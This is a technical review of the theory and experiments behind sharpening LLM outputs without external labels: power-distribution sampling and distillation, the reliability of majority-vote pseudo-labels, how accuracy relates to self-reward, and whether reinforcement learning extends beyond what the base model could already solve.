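*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that temperature sampling and the power distribution can differ. Both start from π(y)^α. The power distribution divides this by the same number for every response. Temperature sampling rescales at each token, so it divides by a product of numbers, one per position, each depending on the tokens chosen so far. The two distributions agree only if that product is the same for every response. The rescaling number at a position is small when the model is unsure, and dividing by a small number raises the result, so temperature sampling favours responses that pass through uncertain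 positions more than the power distribution does.

Tomihari and Sato measure the gap between any two candidate next tokens, a and b. Their result uses the Rényi entropy of order α, which measures how widely a distribution q spreads its probability:

H_α(q) = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σ q(z)^α.

It is zero if one outcome is certain, and log k if k outcomes are equally likely. Let q_a be the base model's distribution over everything that could follow token a, and q_b the same for token b. The power distribution's odds of a against b, divided by the odds under temperature sampling, equal

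exp( (1 − α) · ( H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b) ) ).

Under temperature sampling, token a has weight p(a)^α, where p(a) is its ordinary probability. Under the power distribution, its weight is the sum of the αth powers of the probabilities of all responses that continue from a. This equals p(a)^α · Σ q_a(z)^α, where q_a(z) is the probability of continuation z after a. Dividing the odds between two tokens under the power distribution by their odds under temperature sampling leaves only the ratio of their sums over continuations. By the definition of H_α, each sum equals exp((1 − α)·H_α).

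In the earlier two-token example, "uv" had probability 0.40 and "vu" and "vv" had 0.30 each. Only one continuation follows "u", so the entropy after "u" is zero. Two equally likely continuations follow "v", so the entropy after "v" is log 2. With α = 4, the formula favours "u" by a factor of 2³ = 8. Temperature sampling sets the odds of "u" against "v" at (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 0.2 to 1, and multiplying by 8 gives about 1.6 to 1. These odds correspond to the 16% and 61% in the first section. If "v" had ten equally likely continuations, the factor would be 1,000.

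According to Karan and Du, the power distribution favours a token that leads to a few likely continuations over one that leads to many unlikely ones. They describe this as an advantage for reasoning because it builds in a kind of planning. Avoiding the unlikely continuations makes sense if they are different mistakes. But they may also be many ways of writing the same correct solution, and the power distribution penalises them just as heavily.

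Grouping responses by answer instead of by next token makes the penalty visible. Under the power distribution, an answer with total probability P has a weight of

P^α · exp( (1 − α) · H_α ),

where H_α is now the entropy of the different wordings of that answer. For answer B this is 0.8⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.0004, as before. A vote depends only on P. In long responses the number of wordings is enormous, and the second factor can overwhelm the first. Suppose that answer C has 148 times as many equally likely wordings as answer D. At exponent 4, C's weight shrinks by a factor of 148³, about 3.2 million, relative to D's, and C would have to be more than 40 times as common as D to stay ahead. Training on the log-probability and training on votes therefore lead to the same answer only when the more common answers don't also have far more varied wordings.

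The average log-probability per token isn't enough to determine which of the two distributions a sampler has produced. Tomihari and Sato ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its average log-probability per token was −0.316 under ordinary sampling, −0.077 under the power sampler with exponent 4 and −0.061 under temperature sampling with the same exponent. Temperature sampling scored at least as high as the power sampler, although it targets a different distribution. The random variation in its average between runs was 0.015, about the size of the gap between the two methods.

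### What it costs to reach the power distribution

Sampling the next token from the power distribution requires a sum over continuations for every candidate token, which is infeasible to compute for long responses. Sequential importance sampling instead draws each token from a distribution that is easy to sample from, then multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the probability the token should have had to the probability it did have. Samples with larger weights count for more, so if the weights vary a lot, a few samples dominate and most of the computation is wasted.

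Tomihari and Sato prove that the variance of this ratio at a given step is smallest only when the next token is drawn from the power distribution's own next-token distribution. Computing that distribution already requires the sum over continuations. The ratio always averages 1, and its variance is zero only if the sampling distribution matches the power distribution's next-token distribution. In the two-token example, drawing the first token by temperature sampling gives "u" a ratio of 3.7 and "v" a ratio of 0.46, so a sample that starts with "u" must count eight times as much as one that starts with "v", as the entropy formula predicts.

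Karan and Du's sampler avoids the sum by revising whole drafts. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which proposes an approximation that needs less computation, cites their report that the sampler takes about 8.8 times as much computation as standard sampling on MATH500. Training can move this extra computation to before the model is in use. Step 2 of the proof above implies that maximising the self-reward objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence of the trained model from the power distribution. Doing so directly requires fresh samples from the model throughout training. Tomihari and Sato's method, power self-distillation, swaps the two distributions inside the divergence, so that the average runs over samples from the power distribution. A developer can then draw those samples once, store them and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With one graphics processor per model and dataset,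 drawing the samples took more than a day and fine-tuning took less than an hour.

If the network can represent the power distribution exactly, both versions of the divergence have the same optimum. If it can't, the optima differ, because the reinforcement-learning version mainly penalises the model for producing responses that are rare under the power distribution, while the fine-tuning version mainly penalises it for missing responses that the power distribution produces.

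Tomihari and Sato also bound how sharp the distilled model becomes, in the (ε, δ) sense. The share of prompts on which it gives the likeliest response no more than 1 − δ is, up to constants, at most

log(M/ρ)/(δ·n) + the share of prompts on which the power distribution itself gives that response no more than 1 − δ/2,

where n is the number of training prompts, M bounds the number of models in the class and ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails. More prompts shrink the first term, but only a higher exponent shrinks the second. The question with answers A and B would count against the model at exponent 4, because the power distribution gives the likeliest response only 0.80, and δ = 0.1 requires more than 0.95. In their experiments, which used exponent 4 and 500 mathematics problems for training, the distilled models did come out more accurate than their base models, but the bound concerns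 the likeliest response, not the correct one.

### How often a vote picks the wrong answer

A vote can go wrong in a different way, because it estimates the population majority from a limited number of samples, and that majority may itself be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model, without labels, on the questions it has to answer, and usually rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote.

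Their analysis takes a question with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is correct, and draw an odd number m of independent samples so that ties cannot occur. The population majority is right if ρ is above ½ and wrong if ρ is below ½. Let B be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and let V be the probability that the vote among the m samples differs from the population majority. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

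U = B + (1 − 2B)·V.

U equals V when the population majority is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. In the first case, the vote fails only if the sample's majority happens to differ from the population's. In the second, the vote succeeds only if the two differ.

V shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

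V ≤ exp( −2m·(ρ − ½)² ).

With 33 samples and ρ = 0.7, the exponent is −2 × 33 × 0.04 = −2.64, so the vote is wrong at most about 7% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, which is equally far from ½, the vote is wrong at least about 93% of the time. These bounds are loose, since the exact binomial error rates are 0.8% and 99.2%.

| Samples in the vote | Vote correct if ρ = 0.7 | Vote correct if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
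| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 33 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

On the question with ρ = 0.3, a single sample is right almost a third of the time, but the answer chosen by voting is almost never right.

The closer ρ is to ½, the more samples a reliable vote needs. By the bound, 39 samples keep V below 5% when ρ is 0.7, but the vote needs about 600 when ρ is 0.55 and about 15,000 when ρ is 0.51. Training runs typically use far fewer than 600. Wang, Wang and colleagues drew 32 per question. On 83 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, their samples ranged from nearly unanimous to highly fragmented. On the fragmented problems, a second group of 32 samples could well produce a different most common answer.

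### More than two answers

Most questions in mathematics have many possible wrong answers, and a correct answer can then win with less than half of the samples. It needs only a plurality, that is, more votes than any single rival. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, measure the difficulty by the gap Δ, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one. If Δ is positive, then

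n ≥ 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ²

samples are enough for the vote to return the correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. They also show that with 1/Δ² samples or fewer, there are questions on which the vote fails with a probability that doesn't shrink with Δ. If Δ is zero or negative, the vote fails with high probability.

After n samples, the correct answer leads by about nΔ votes on average, while chance typically shifts that lead by an amount proportional to √n. For the lead to be reliable, nΔ must be several times √n, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ².

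Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30 and seven wrong answers have 0.10 each. Then Δ is 0.20, and 150 samples are enough for 95% reliability. In the two-answer case, the same 0.30 made the vote almost certain to fail. If the correct answer has 0.30 but one wrong answer has 0.40 and the rest is scattered among the others, Δ is −0.10 and the vote converges on the wrong answer with 0.40.

Which answer is most common also depends on the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. For example, a model might give the correct answer in 40% of its samples, writing it as ½ in half of them and as 0.5 in the other half. A program that counts the two forms separately would treat a wrong answer given in 30% of samples as the most common.

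Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, calculate how much the accuracy of voting depends on whether wrong answers agree. They consider a pool of 20 responses, of which 8 are correct and agree, and draw 9 at random for a vote. If all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, the vote is correct 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is correct 97.8% of the time, because the correct answer wins outright whenever it appears at least twice. A single response is correct 40% of the time in both cases, so a benchmark that records only how many responses were correct is not enough to determine how well voting would work.

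Gui and colleagues show that the effect of adding votes also depends on how the wrong responses are split between answers. In another of their examples, 2 of 7 responses are correct. If the five wrong ones split 3, 1 and 1 between three answers, a vote of three responses is right about 28% of the time, but a vote of all seven is never right because the answer with three votes wins. If they split 2, 2 and 1, using seven votes instead of three raises accuracy from about 30% to 33%.

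Statisticians have also worked on deciding when to stop sampling. *CITE* (2026) describes a certificate from Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's 2025 work on certified self-consistency that lets a user check after every sample whether the leading answer is secure, without the repeated checks weakening the guarantee. According to *CITE*, the certificate requires more than a plurality because it compares the leading answer with all the others combined. An answer with probability 0.40 against ten others at 0.06 each is far more likely than any one of them but less likely than the ten together, so no number of samples could establish a majority for it. By the formula of Huang, Li and colleagues, 52 samples would still be enough to put it first with 95% reliability. Either kind of certificate shows only that the leading answer is the model's most probable one, not that it is correct.

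Huang, Li and colleagues compare voting with best-of-n selection, which needs only about 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ samples. In the example with Δ = 0.20 this is 30 instead of 150. Best-of-n needs fewer samples because the correct answer has to appear only once for the reward to select it. This assumes a reward that is highest for the correct answer. They argue that the assumption loses no generality when Δ is positive, since the answer's total probability is itself such a reward. But calculating that probability means adding up the probabilities of every response that leads to the answer. In practice one estimates it by sampling, which again requires the number of samples a vote needs. The log-probability of a single response is easy to compute but may favour a different answer. If B is correct in the example with answers A and B, best-of-n by log-probability becomes less accurate as n grows.

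### When the samples are not independent

All of these calculations assume independent samples. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, consider samples that share a hidden factor Z. Each sample then comes from the distribution p(y | Z), which can differ from the overall distribution p(y). A vote therefore finds the most common answer for that value of Z, which may not be the most common answer overall.

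Suppose an ambiguous question has two readings, and every sample in a group uses the same one. With probability 0.6 the group gets the first reading, under which 90% of samples are correct. With probability 0.4 it gets the second, under which 25% are correct. Overall, 64% of samples are correct, so a vote over enough independent samples would almost always be right. But a vote within one group is wrong about 40% of the time, however large the group, because its samples share a reading. Drawing a new reading for each sample fixes this.

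It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Du and colleagues assume the common factor Z in their theorem. Separate samples from a fixed model and prompt are independent. If Z is the prompt's wording or the model's current parameters, then p(y | Z) is the distribution being sampled, and the error is the same as a wrong majority answer in that distribution.

Votes can also misstate rewards even without correlation. On a two-answer question with ρ = 0.3, about 70% of responses earn the majority-vote reward, although only 30% are correct. Du and colleagues also object that a vote discards information about the losing answers. In one example, a wrong answer appears seven times and the correct one four times, and the correct one gets no reward under majority voting. Their alternative bases each answer's reward on its share of the samples, adjusted for how uncertain the model was about the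 tokens that led to it, which gives the correct answer 0.24. The wrong answer still has the larger share, so only the uncertainty adjustment can reverse the order. Whether it does so in the right cases depends on whether the model is more certain when it is correct.

### Why more samples cannot repair a wrong majority

Drawing more samples reduces the error due to chance in the vote, but it does not correct a wrong population majority. Suppose ρ is at least γ away from ½ on every question, and let w be the share of questions on which the population majority is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the average error rate of a vote over m samples then differs from w by at most exp(−2mγ²). With w = 20%, γ = 0.2 and 33 samples, the average error lies between 13% and 27%. With 100 or more samples, it is within 0.04 percentage points of 20%.

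More training data doesn't remove this error either. In their bound on the loss of a model trained on voted labels, one term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, but a separate term for the vote's average error rate does not. In their experiments with 16, 32 and 64 samples per question, larger groups gave steadier labels and steadier training, as a smaller V should.

The size of the winning share does little to show whether the majority answer is correct. A vote of 31 to 1 is strong evidence that another group of samples would produce the same winner, but a confidently mistaken model could produce the same vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore use the share only to make training more cautious where the vote is close, and accept that a wrong population majority is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision. If the majority is wrong, each round of repeated majority-vote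 training rewards the wrong answer again.

More computing power does not remove the obstacle, because counting a model's answers does not show which one is correct. A model might give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time on each of two questions, with the common answer correct on the first question and the rare answer correct on the second. However many samples a developer draws, the counts for the two questions will look alike. Always choosing the common answer gets only one question right, as does always choosing the rare one.

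## When does sharpening make answers more accurate?

Sharpening makes a model more accurate on a question when its more likely responses are correct more often than its less likely ones. For the power distribution, Tomihari and Sato express this as an exact formula for how fast accuracy changes at each exponent. From the formula, one can calculate when further sharpening raises accuracy and when it starts to lower it.

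### The covariance identity

Take a single question. Let L(y) = log π(y) be the self-reward of response y, and let c(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of the power distribution with exponent α, written π_α, is the chance that one sample from it is correct:

A(α) = Σ π_α(y)·c(y).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Tomihari and Sato's Proposition 4 states that

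dA/dα = Cov(c, L), with all averages taken under π_α.

The proof is short:

1. Because π(y)^α = exp(α·L(y)), we can write π_α(y) = exp(α·L(y))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(α·L(y)) over all responses.
2. The derivative of log Z with respect to α is Σ π_α(y)·L(y), which is the average of L under π_α. Call it m.
3. The derivative of log π_α(y) is therefore L(y) − m, so π_α(y) changes at the rate π_α(y)·(L(y) − m). Responses with above-average log-probability gain probability and the rest lose it.
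4. Multiplying by c(y) and summing gives Σ π_α(y)·c(y)·L(y) − m·A(α), which is the covariance.

Because c is always 0 or 1, the covariance also equals

A·(1 − A)·(average L of the correct responses − average L of the wrong ones).

The bracket determines whether accuracy rises or falls. The factor A·(1 − A) is at most ¼ and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. A model that is almost never right therefore gains very little at first, even if its rare correct responses are more likely than its wrong ones.

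Tomihari and Sato add that accuracy never falls if the true reward is an increasing linear function of the log-probability. That condition hardly ever holds for right-or-wrong questions, because c takes only two values and L would have to do the same. For the average over many questions, it is enough that, among questions on which the model spreads its probability in the same way, likelier responses are correct at least as often as less likely ones. The average covariance then can't be negative, because the share of correct responses never falls as L rises. The well-calibrated model in the first section, with responses at 50%, 30% and 20%, meets this condition, which is why sharpening raised its accuracy overall.

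### Accuracy can rise and then fall

Accuracy on a single question may peak at a moderate exponent. Suppose a model gives the only correct response a probability of 0.25, one wrong response 0.30, and 45 other wrong responses 0.01 each.

| Exponent | Correct response | Leading wrong response | The other 45 together | Rate of change of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
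| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | below 0.001 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At exponent 1, the correct response has a log-probability of −1.39, while the wrong ones average −3.24 because the 45 rare responses pull their average down. Raising the exponent first reduces the probability of those 45, so accuracy rises, peaking at 0.398 at an exponent of about 1.96. By exponent 2, the likeliest wrong response holds most of the wrong responses' probability, and their average has risen to −1.37, just above the correct response. Further sharpening mostly moves probability from the correct response to the likelier wrong one.

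If only one response is correct, accuracy can change direction at most once as the exponent increases, from rising to falling. The covariance is positive only while L for the correct response exceeds the average m, and m keeps increasing with the exponent because its derivative is the variance of L. With several correct responses, accuracy can also fall and then rise. Suppose that one correct response has probability 0.20, 400 rewordings of it have 0.001 each, and four wrong responses have 0.10 each. Accuracy is 0.60 at exponent 1, about 0.45 at exponent 1.5 and 0.80 at exponent 4. Mild sharpening takes most of the probability away from the rare correct wordings before the likely one has gained enough to make up for the loss.

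A benchmark score averages many such curves, each with its own peak. The exponent of 4 used in the experiments described so far is therefore a compromise, too high for some questions and too low for others.

### The accuracy of a fully sharpened model

As the exponent grows, accuracy on a question approaches 1 if the most likely response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Trained models only approach this limit, but Huang and colleagues' definition of an (ε, δ)-sharpened model bounds how far a model's accuracy can be from it. Let a* be the share of prompts whose most likely response is correct, and assume there are no ties.

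- On at least a share 1 − ε of prompts, the trained model returns the likeliest response with probability 1 − δ or more. If that response is correct, the model is right at least 1 − δ of the time. If it is wrong, the model is right at most δ of the time. In both cases its accuracy is within δ of what the likeliest response would score.
- On the other prompts, a share of at most ε, the two can differ by as much as 1.

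The trained model's accuracy, averaged over all prompts, is within ε + δ of a*. With a* = 60%, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it is between 45% and 75%. When δ is below ½, greedy decoding removes the δ term and narrows the range to 55% to 65%, as in the earlier calculation.

A model that meets the definition with small ε and δ thus can't do much better than a*, however many samples and prompts the training used. It can also end up worse than the base model. On the question with 47 responses, the likeliest response is wrong, so complete sharpening lowers accuracy from 0.25 to 0, while stopping near exponent 2 raises it to 0.40. The theorems count complete sharpening as success here and stopping near exponent 2 as failure.

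Measuring a* for a real model would require finding the likeliest response to each question, which is a hard search problem. Tomihari and Sato approximated this with a version of Karan and Du's sampler that accepts a revision only if it is more probable than the current draft, which corresponds to an infinite exponent. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.728 with this sampler and 0.714 with exponent 4, so accuracy showed no sign of falling. But the search tried only ten revisions for each 192-token block. Its responses had barely higher log-probability per token than those of the ordinary power sampler (−0.075 against −0.077), so the true likeliest responses could be quite different.

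### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the sharpening mechanism in 2024 with seven language models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 series, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. All are far behind current systems, so the results are useful for testing the mechanism but not for judging what models can do now. The models solved elementary school arithmetic (GSM8k), competition mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An eighth model was fine-tuned to play Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24.

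For each question they drew 50 responses, kept the one with the highest log-probability, and compared it with the greedy response. The selected responses were more accurate than single random samples for every pairing of model and task. Greedy decoding was harder to beat. Every model improved on it for at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved, but many pairings may have shown no gain.

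Accuracy usually stopped improving after 10 or 20 samples, so selection takes little compute, but it may not have found the most likely response. The 300-token response in the earlier example, with a probability of 1 in 9,300, would appear among 50 samples about once in 200 tries. Best-of-50 is probably a mild form of sharpening for long responses, and these results provide little evidence about a*.

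For some pairings, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Huang and colleagues found two causes:

- Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were too weak on the task for their log-probability to be a good signal.
- Selection favoured short responses. On GSM8k, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lost accuracy because the shorter responses left out the step-by-step reasoning that it needed.

Dividing the log-probability by the response's length removes much of this bias, and a majority vote does not use length. Both generally gave larger gains than the raw log-probability.

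Huang and colleagues also found that, for every pairing, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison pools responses to all questions. Suppose that on easy questions every response has log-probability −20 and 90% are correct, and that on hard questions every response has −60 and 10% are correct. The pooled correct responses are much more likely than the incorrect ones, but sharpening doesn't improve accuracy, because log-probability and correctness have zero covariance within each question. The selection experiments avoid this problem because they only compare responses to the same question.

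They also reported that nearly every model answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 attempts, and took this as a sign that a better self-reward could produce larger gains. On true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks, however, random guessing would almost always do the same, so the finding means more for MATH and GSM8k.

To test whether training can preserve the gains, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their own best-of-50 responses. They then compared single samples from each fine-tuned model with greedy responses from its original version.

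| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy | Increase in average log-probability of a whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% | 48.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8k | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% | 5.7 |

The accuracy gains are relative, so 19.2% would take an accuracy of 50% to about 60%. The log-probability figures are absolute differences. On GSM8k, log-probability rose least and did not track accuracy well during training. The Mistral result varied a lot between runs (±5.6), and that model got worse at first, then spent about 90% of its training steps recovering. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only pairings for which best-of-N selection had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

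### Newer experiments with the power distribution

Tomihari and Sato (2026) compare several ways to sharpen the distribution of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, running each method four times on MATH500. The last column of the table below shows the result of keeping the response with the highest self-reward from the four runs.

| Model and sampling method | Accuracy of one response | Average log-probability per token | Accuracy of best of four |
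|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary sampling | 0.508 | −0.316 | 0.680 |
| Base, token temperature 0.25 | 0.683 | −0.061 | 0.756 |
| Base, power sampler, exponent 4 | 0.714 | −0.077 | 0.742 |
| Distilled, ordinary sampling | 0.643 | −0.089 | 0.764 |
| Distilled, token temperature 0.25 | 0.722 | −0.043 | 0.768 |

Most of the improvement on the base model comes from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Power sampling adds three percentage points but takes roughly nine times the computation. The distilled model, which Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned on 500 power samples, matches the power sampler when it also uses a low temperature. With ordinary sampling it scores 0.643, which is lower than the base model's score at low temperature.

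Token temperature reached a higher self-reward than power sampling but a lower accuracy, although the gap in self-reward is no larger than the random variation noted earlier. Distilled Phi-3.5-mini is a clearer case on the same problems. Its average log-probability per token was −0.118, against −0.175 for the power sampler, with variation between runs of 0.002 or less, but its accuracy was 0.470, against 0.513. These results are consistent with the covariance identity, which describes how accuracy changes as the exponent of the power distribution grows. Temperature sampling and imperfect distillation produce other distributions, which can have higher self-reward and fewer correct answers.

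Tomihari and Sato also bound how much of the power distribution's gain a distilled model keeps. If G is the gain in accuracy from the base model to the power distribution, the distilled model gains at least

G − √(D/2),

where D is the KL divergence from the power distribution to the distilled model, averaged over prompts. If we take the power sampler's gain of 0.206 as an estimate of G, the bound guarantees an improvement only if D is below about 0.085. Spread over a response of 300 tokens, that is less than 0.0003 per token, which is a very close match. In practice, the distilled model kept about two thirds of the gain (0.135 out of 0.206), so the bound is probably much more pessimistic than necessary.

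Part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Tomihari and Sato print the responses to one geometry question, whose answer is 17. With ordinary sampling, the base model worked out 17 correctly but got no credit because it stopped without putting the answer in the required format. The power sampler's response earned credit, although it included Python code that was never run, with invented output. One question can't show how common this is, but a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions is likely to lose marks on format, and sharpening could recover some of them.

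Two further checks tested whether the gain depends on how self-reward relates to correctness. The first used a network of the same kind with random weights. Power sampling raised its average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero. This confirms that sharpening alone does not produce correct answers. It doesn't test a capable model whose confidence is misplaced, because correctness can't vary with self-reward if no response is ever correct.

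The other check replaced correctness with artificial rewards, which Tomihari and Sato made by mixing the self-reward, in varying proportions, with a random-looking number computed from the text of each response. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance between the mixed reward and the self-reward, from negative to positive. The construction more or less guarantees this result, because power sampling raises the self-reward and has no systematic effect on the random part. The gain must therefore be proportional to the self-reward's share of the mixture. The check confirms that the algebra works on real samples but provides no evidence about accuracy in mathematics.

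The results for other models and tasks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Model | Base, ordinary | Base, power sampler | Distilled, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.410 | 0.706 | 0.631 |
| MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.449 | 0.513 | 0.470 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.326 | 0.573 | 0.425 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.549 | 0.712 | 0.634 |
| GPQA (science) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.100 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
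| GPQA (science) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.244 | 0.283 | 0.280 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.075 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The gains are large where the base model already solves a fair share of the problems and small where it solves almost none, as the factor A·(1 − A) would suggest. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The base model scored 10%, which suggests that many of its responses contained no usable answer, and sharpening raised its score only to about the level of guessing. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a score of 0.133 means four correct answers.

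Training directly on the self-reward did much less for accuracy. Tomihari and Sato used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. With a penalty of β = 0.33, for which the theoretical optimum is the power distribution with exponent 4, single samples from the trained model were correct 49.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the base model. Two weaker penalties gave 49.5% and 52.2%. The self-reward rose to between −0.197 and −0.224 per token, still far below the power sampler's −0.077. The algorithm evidently stopped well short of the optimum, so the result is evidence only against this way of reaching the power distribution.

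These models all have roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tomihari and Sato also cannot fully rule out that benchmark problems appeared in the models' pre-training data. A memorised solution is likely under the model and correct, so contamination would create a positive covariance that would not carry over to new questions.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can judge its own responses in ways other than log-probability. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) studies a general procedure in which the model verifies its outputs, filters or reweights them accordingly, and then trains on the result. The paper measures the procedure's potential by the generation-verification gap, the average quality of the responses after reweighting minus the average before.

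If w(y) is the weight that the model's own verification gives to response y, and quality means correctness, the gap works out as

gap = Cov(w, c) / (average of w),

with the covariance and the average taken under the base model. The gap is positive exactly when correct responses tend to get larger weights. Choosing w(y) = π(y)^(α−1) turns the reweighted distribution into the power distribution, and the gap is then the total change in accuracy between exponent 1 and exponent α. In the example with 47 responses, α = 2 gives an average weight of 0.157 and a covariance of 0.023. The gap is 0.148, which takes accuracy from 0.25 to 0.398.

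A model can be an accurate verifier and still have a gap of zero. If 90% of its responses are correct and it approves all of them, it judges 90% correctly, but its approval doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. If instead half of its responses are correct, and it approves 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, then 80% of the approved responses are correct and the gap is 0.30. The relative gap divides this by the remaining room for improvement, here 0.50, which gives 0.60. Song and co-authors found no gain for small models or on trivia questions.

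*Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) starts from the same idea. It treats a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions as two quantities that change during training, and attributes improvement to the difference between them.

The reason for the gap probably depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* distinguishes three kinds of gap. In a computational gap, checking a solution takes less work than finding one. In a factual gap, recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. In an aesthetic gap, a model can prefer writing that it could not have produced. The paper describes experiments on factual gaps in which eight open models learned 150 invented facts. The models could verify a fact before they could state it, and when they later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it sooner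 than the ability to verify it. When training replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still approved the old one too. A self-reward based on such judgements can't distinguish an outdated answer from a current one.

These experiments gave the models equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates. In self-training, the model generates the candidates itself, and nearly all of them are wrong when the answer is a fact it can recognise but rarely recall. If only 2% of its responses are correct, the verifier that approves 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones raises accuracy to just 7.5%.

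## Do trained models stay within what the base model could already do?

The sharpening theory limits what a model can gain from self-reward. By the data-processing argument, a model that trains only on its own signals acquires no new information about which answers are correct. Raising probabilities to a power also can't make new responses possible, because zero to any power above 1 is still zero. A model can still become more accurate with the same number of attempts, which is the purpose of sharpening. It would be evidence against the theory if a model trained on self-reward alone solved problems its base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

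Researchers have mostly looked for such problems in models trained with verified reward, as part of a broader dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only sharpens them. Verified reward adds outside information, so the data-processing bound does not apply. If a model trained this way still stays within what its base model could do, self-reward is unlikely to take it further. But if verified reward does take a model further, that doesn't show that self-reward can.

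### Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

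| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better when the user wants a single answer, and the base model is better when the user can check 64 answers, for instance by running a program's tests. Without a checker, the base model's advantage is hard to use, since a majority vote would probably miss a correct answer that appears in only 10% of samples.

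Researchers can estimate pass@k for different values of k from a single batch of n responses. They count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all groups of k responses that contain at least one correct response, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct responses out of 10, the estimate of pass@3 is 0.53.

Language models give nearly every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts almost every problem would count as solvable. Pass@k therefore measures only what a model can solve within a chosen number of attempts, typically 128 to 1,024.

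### Verified reward with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verified rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

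They also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. The table gives the percentage it solved of 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and of MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
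| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

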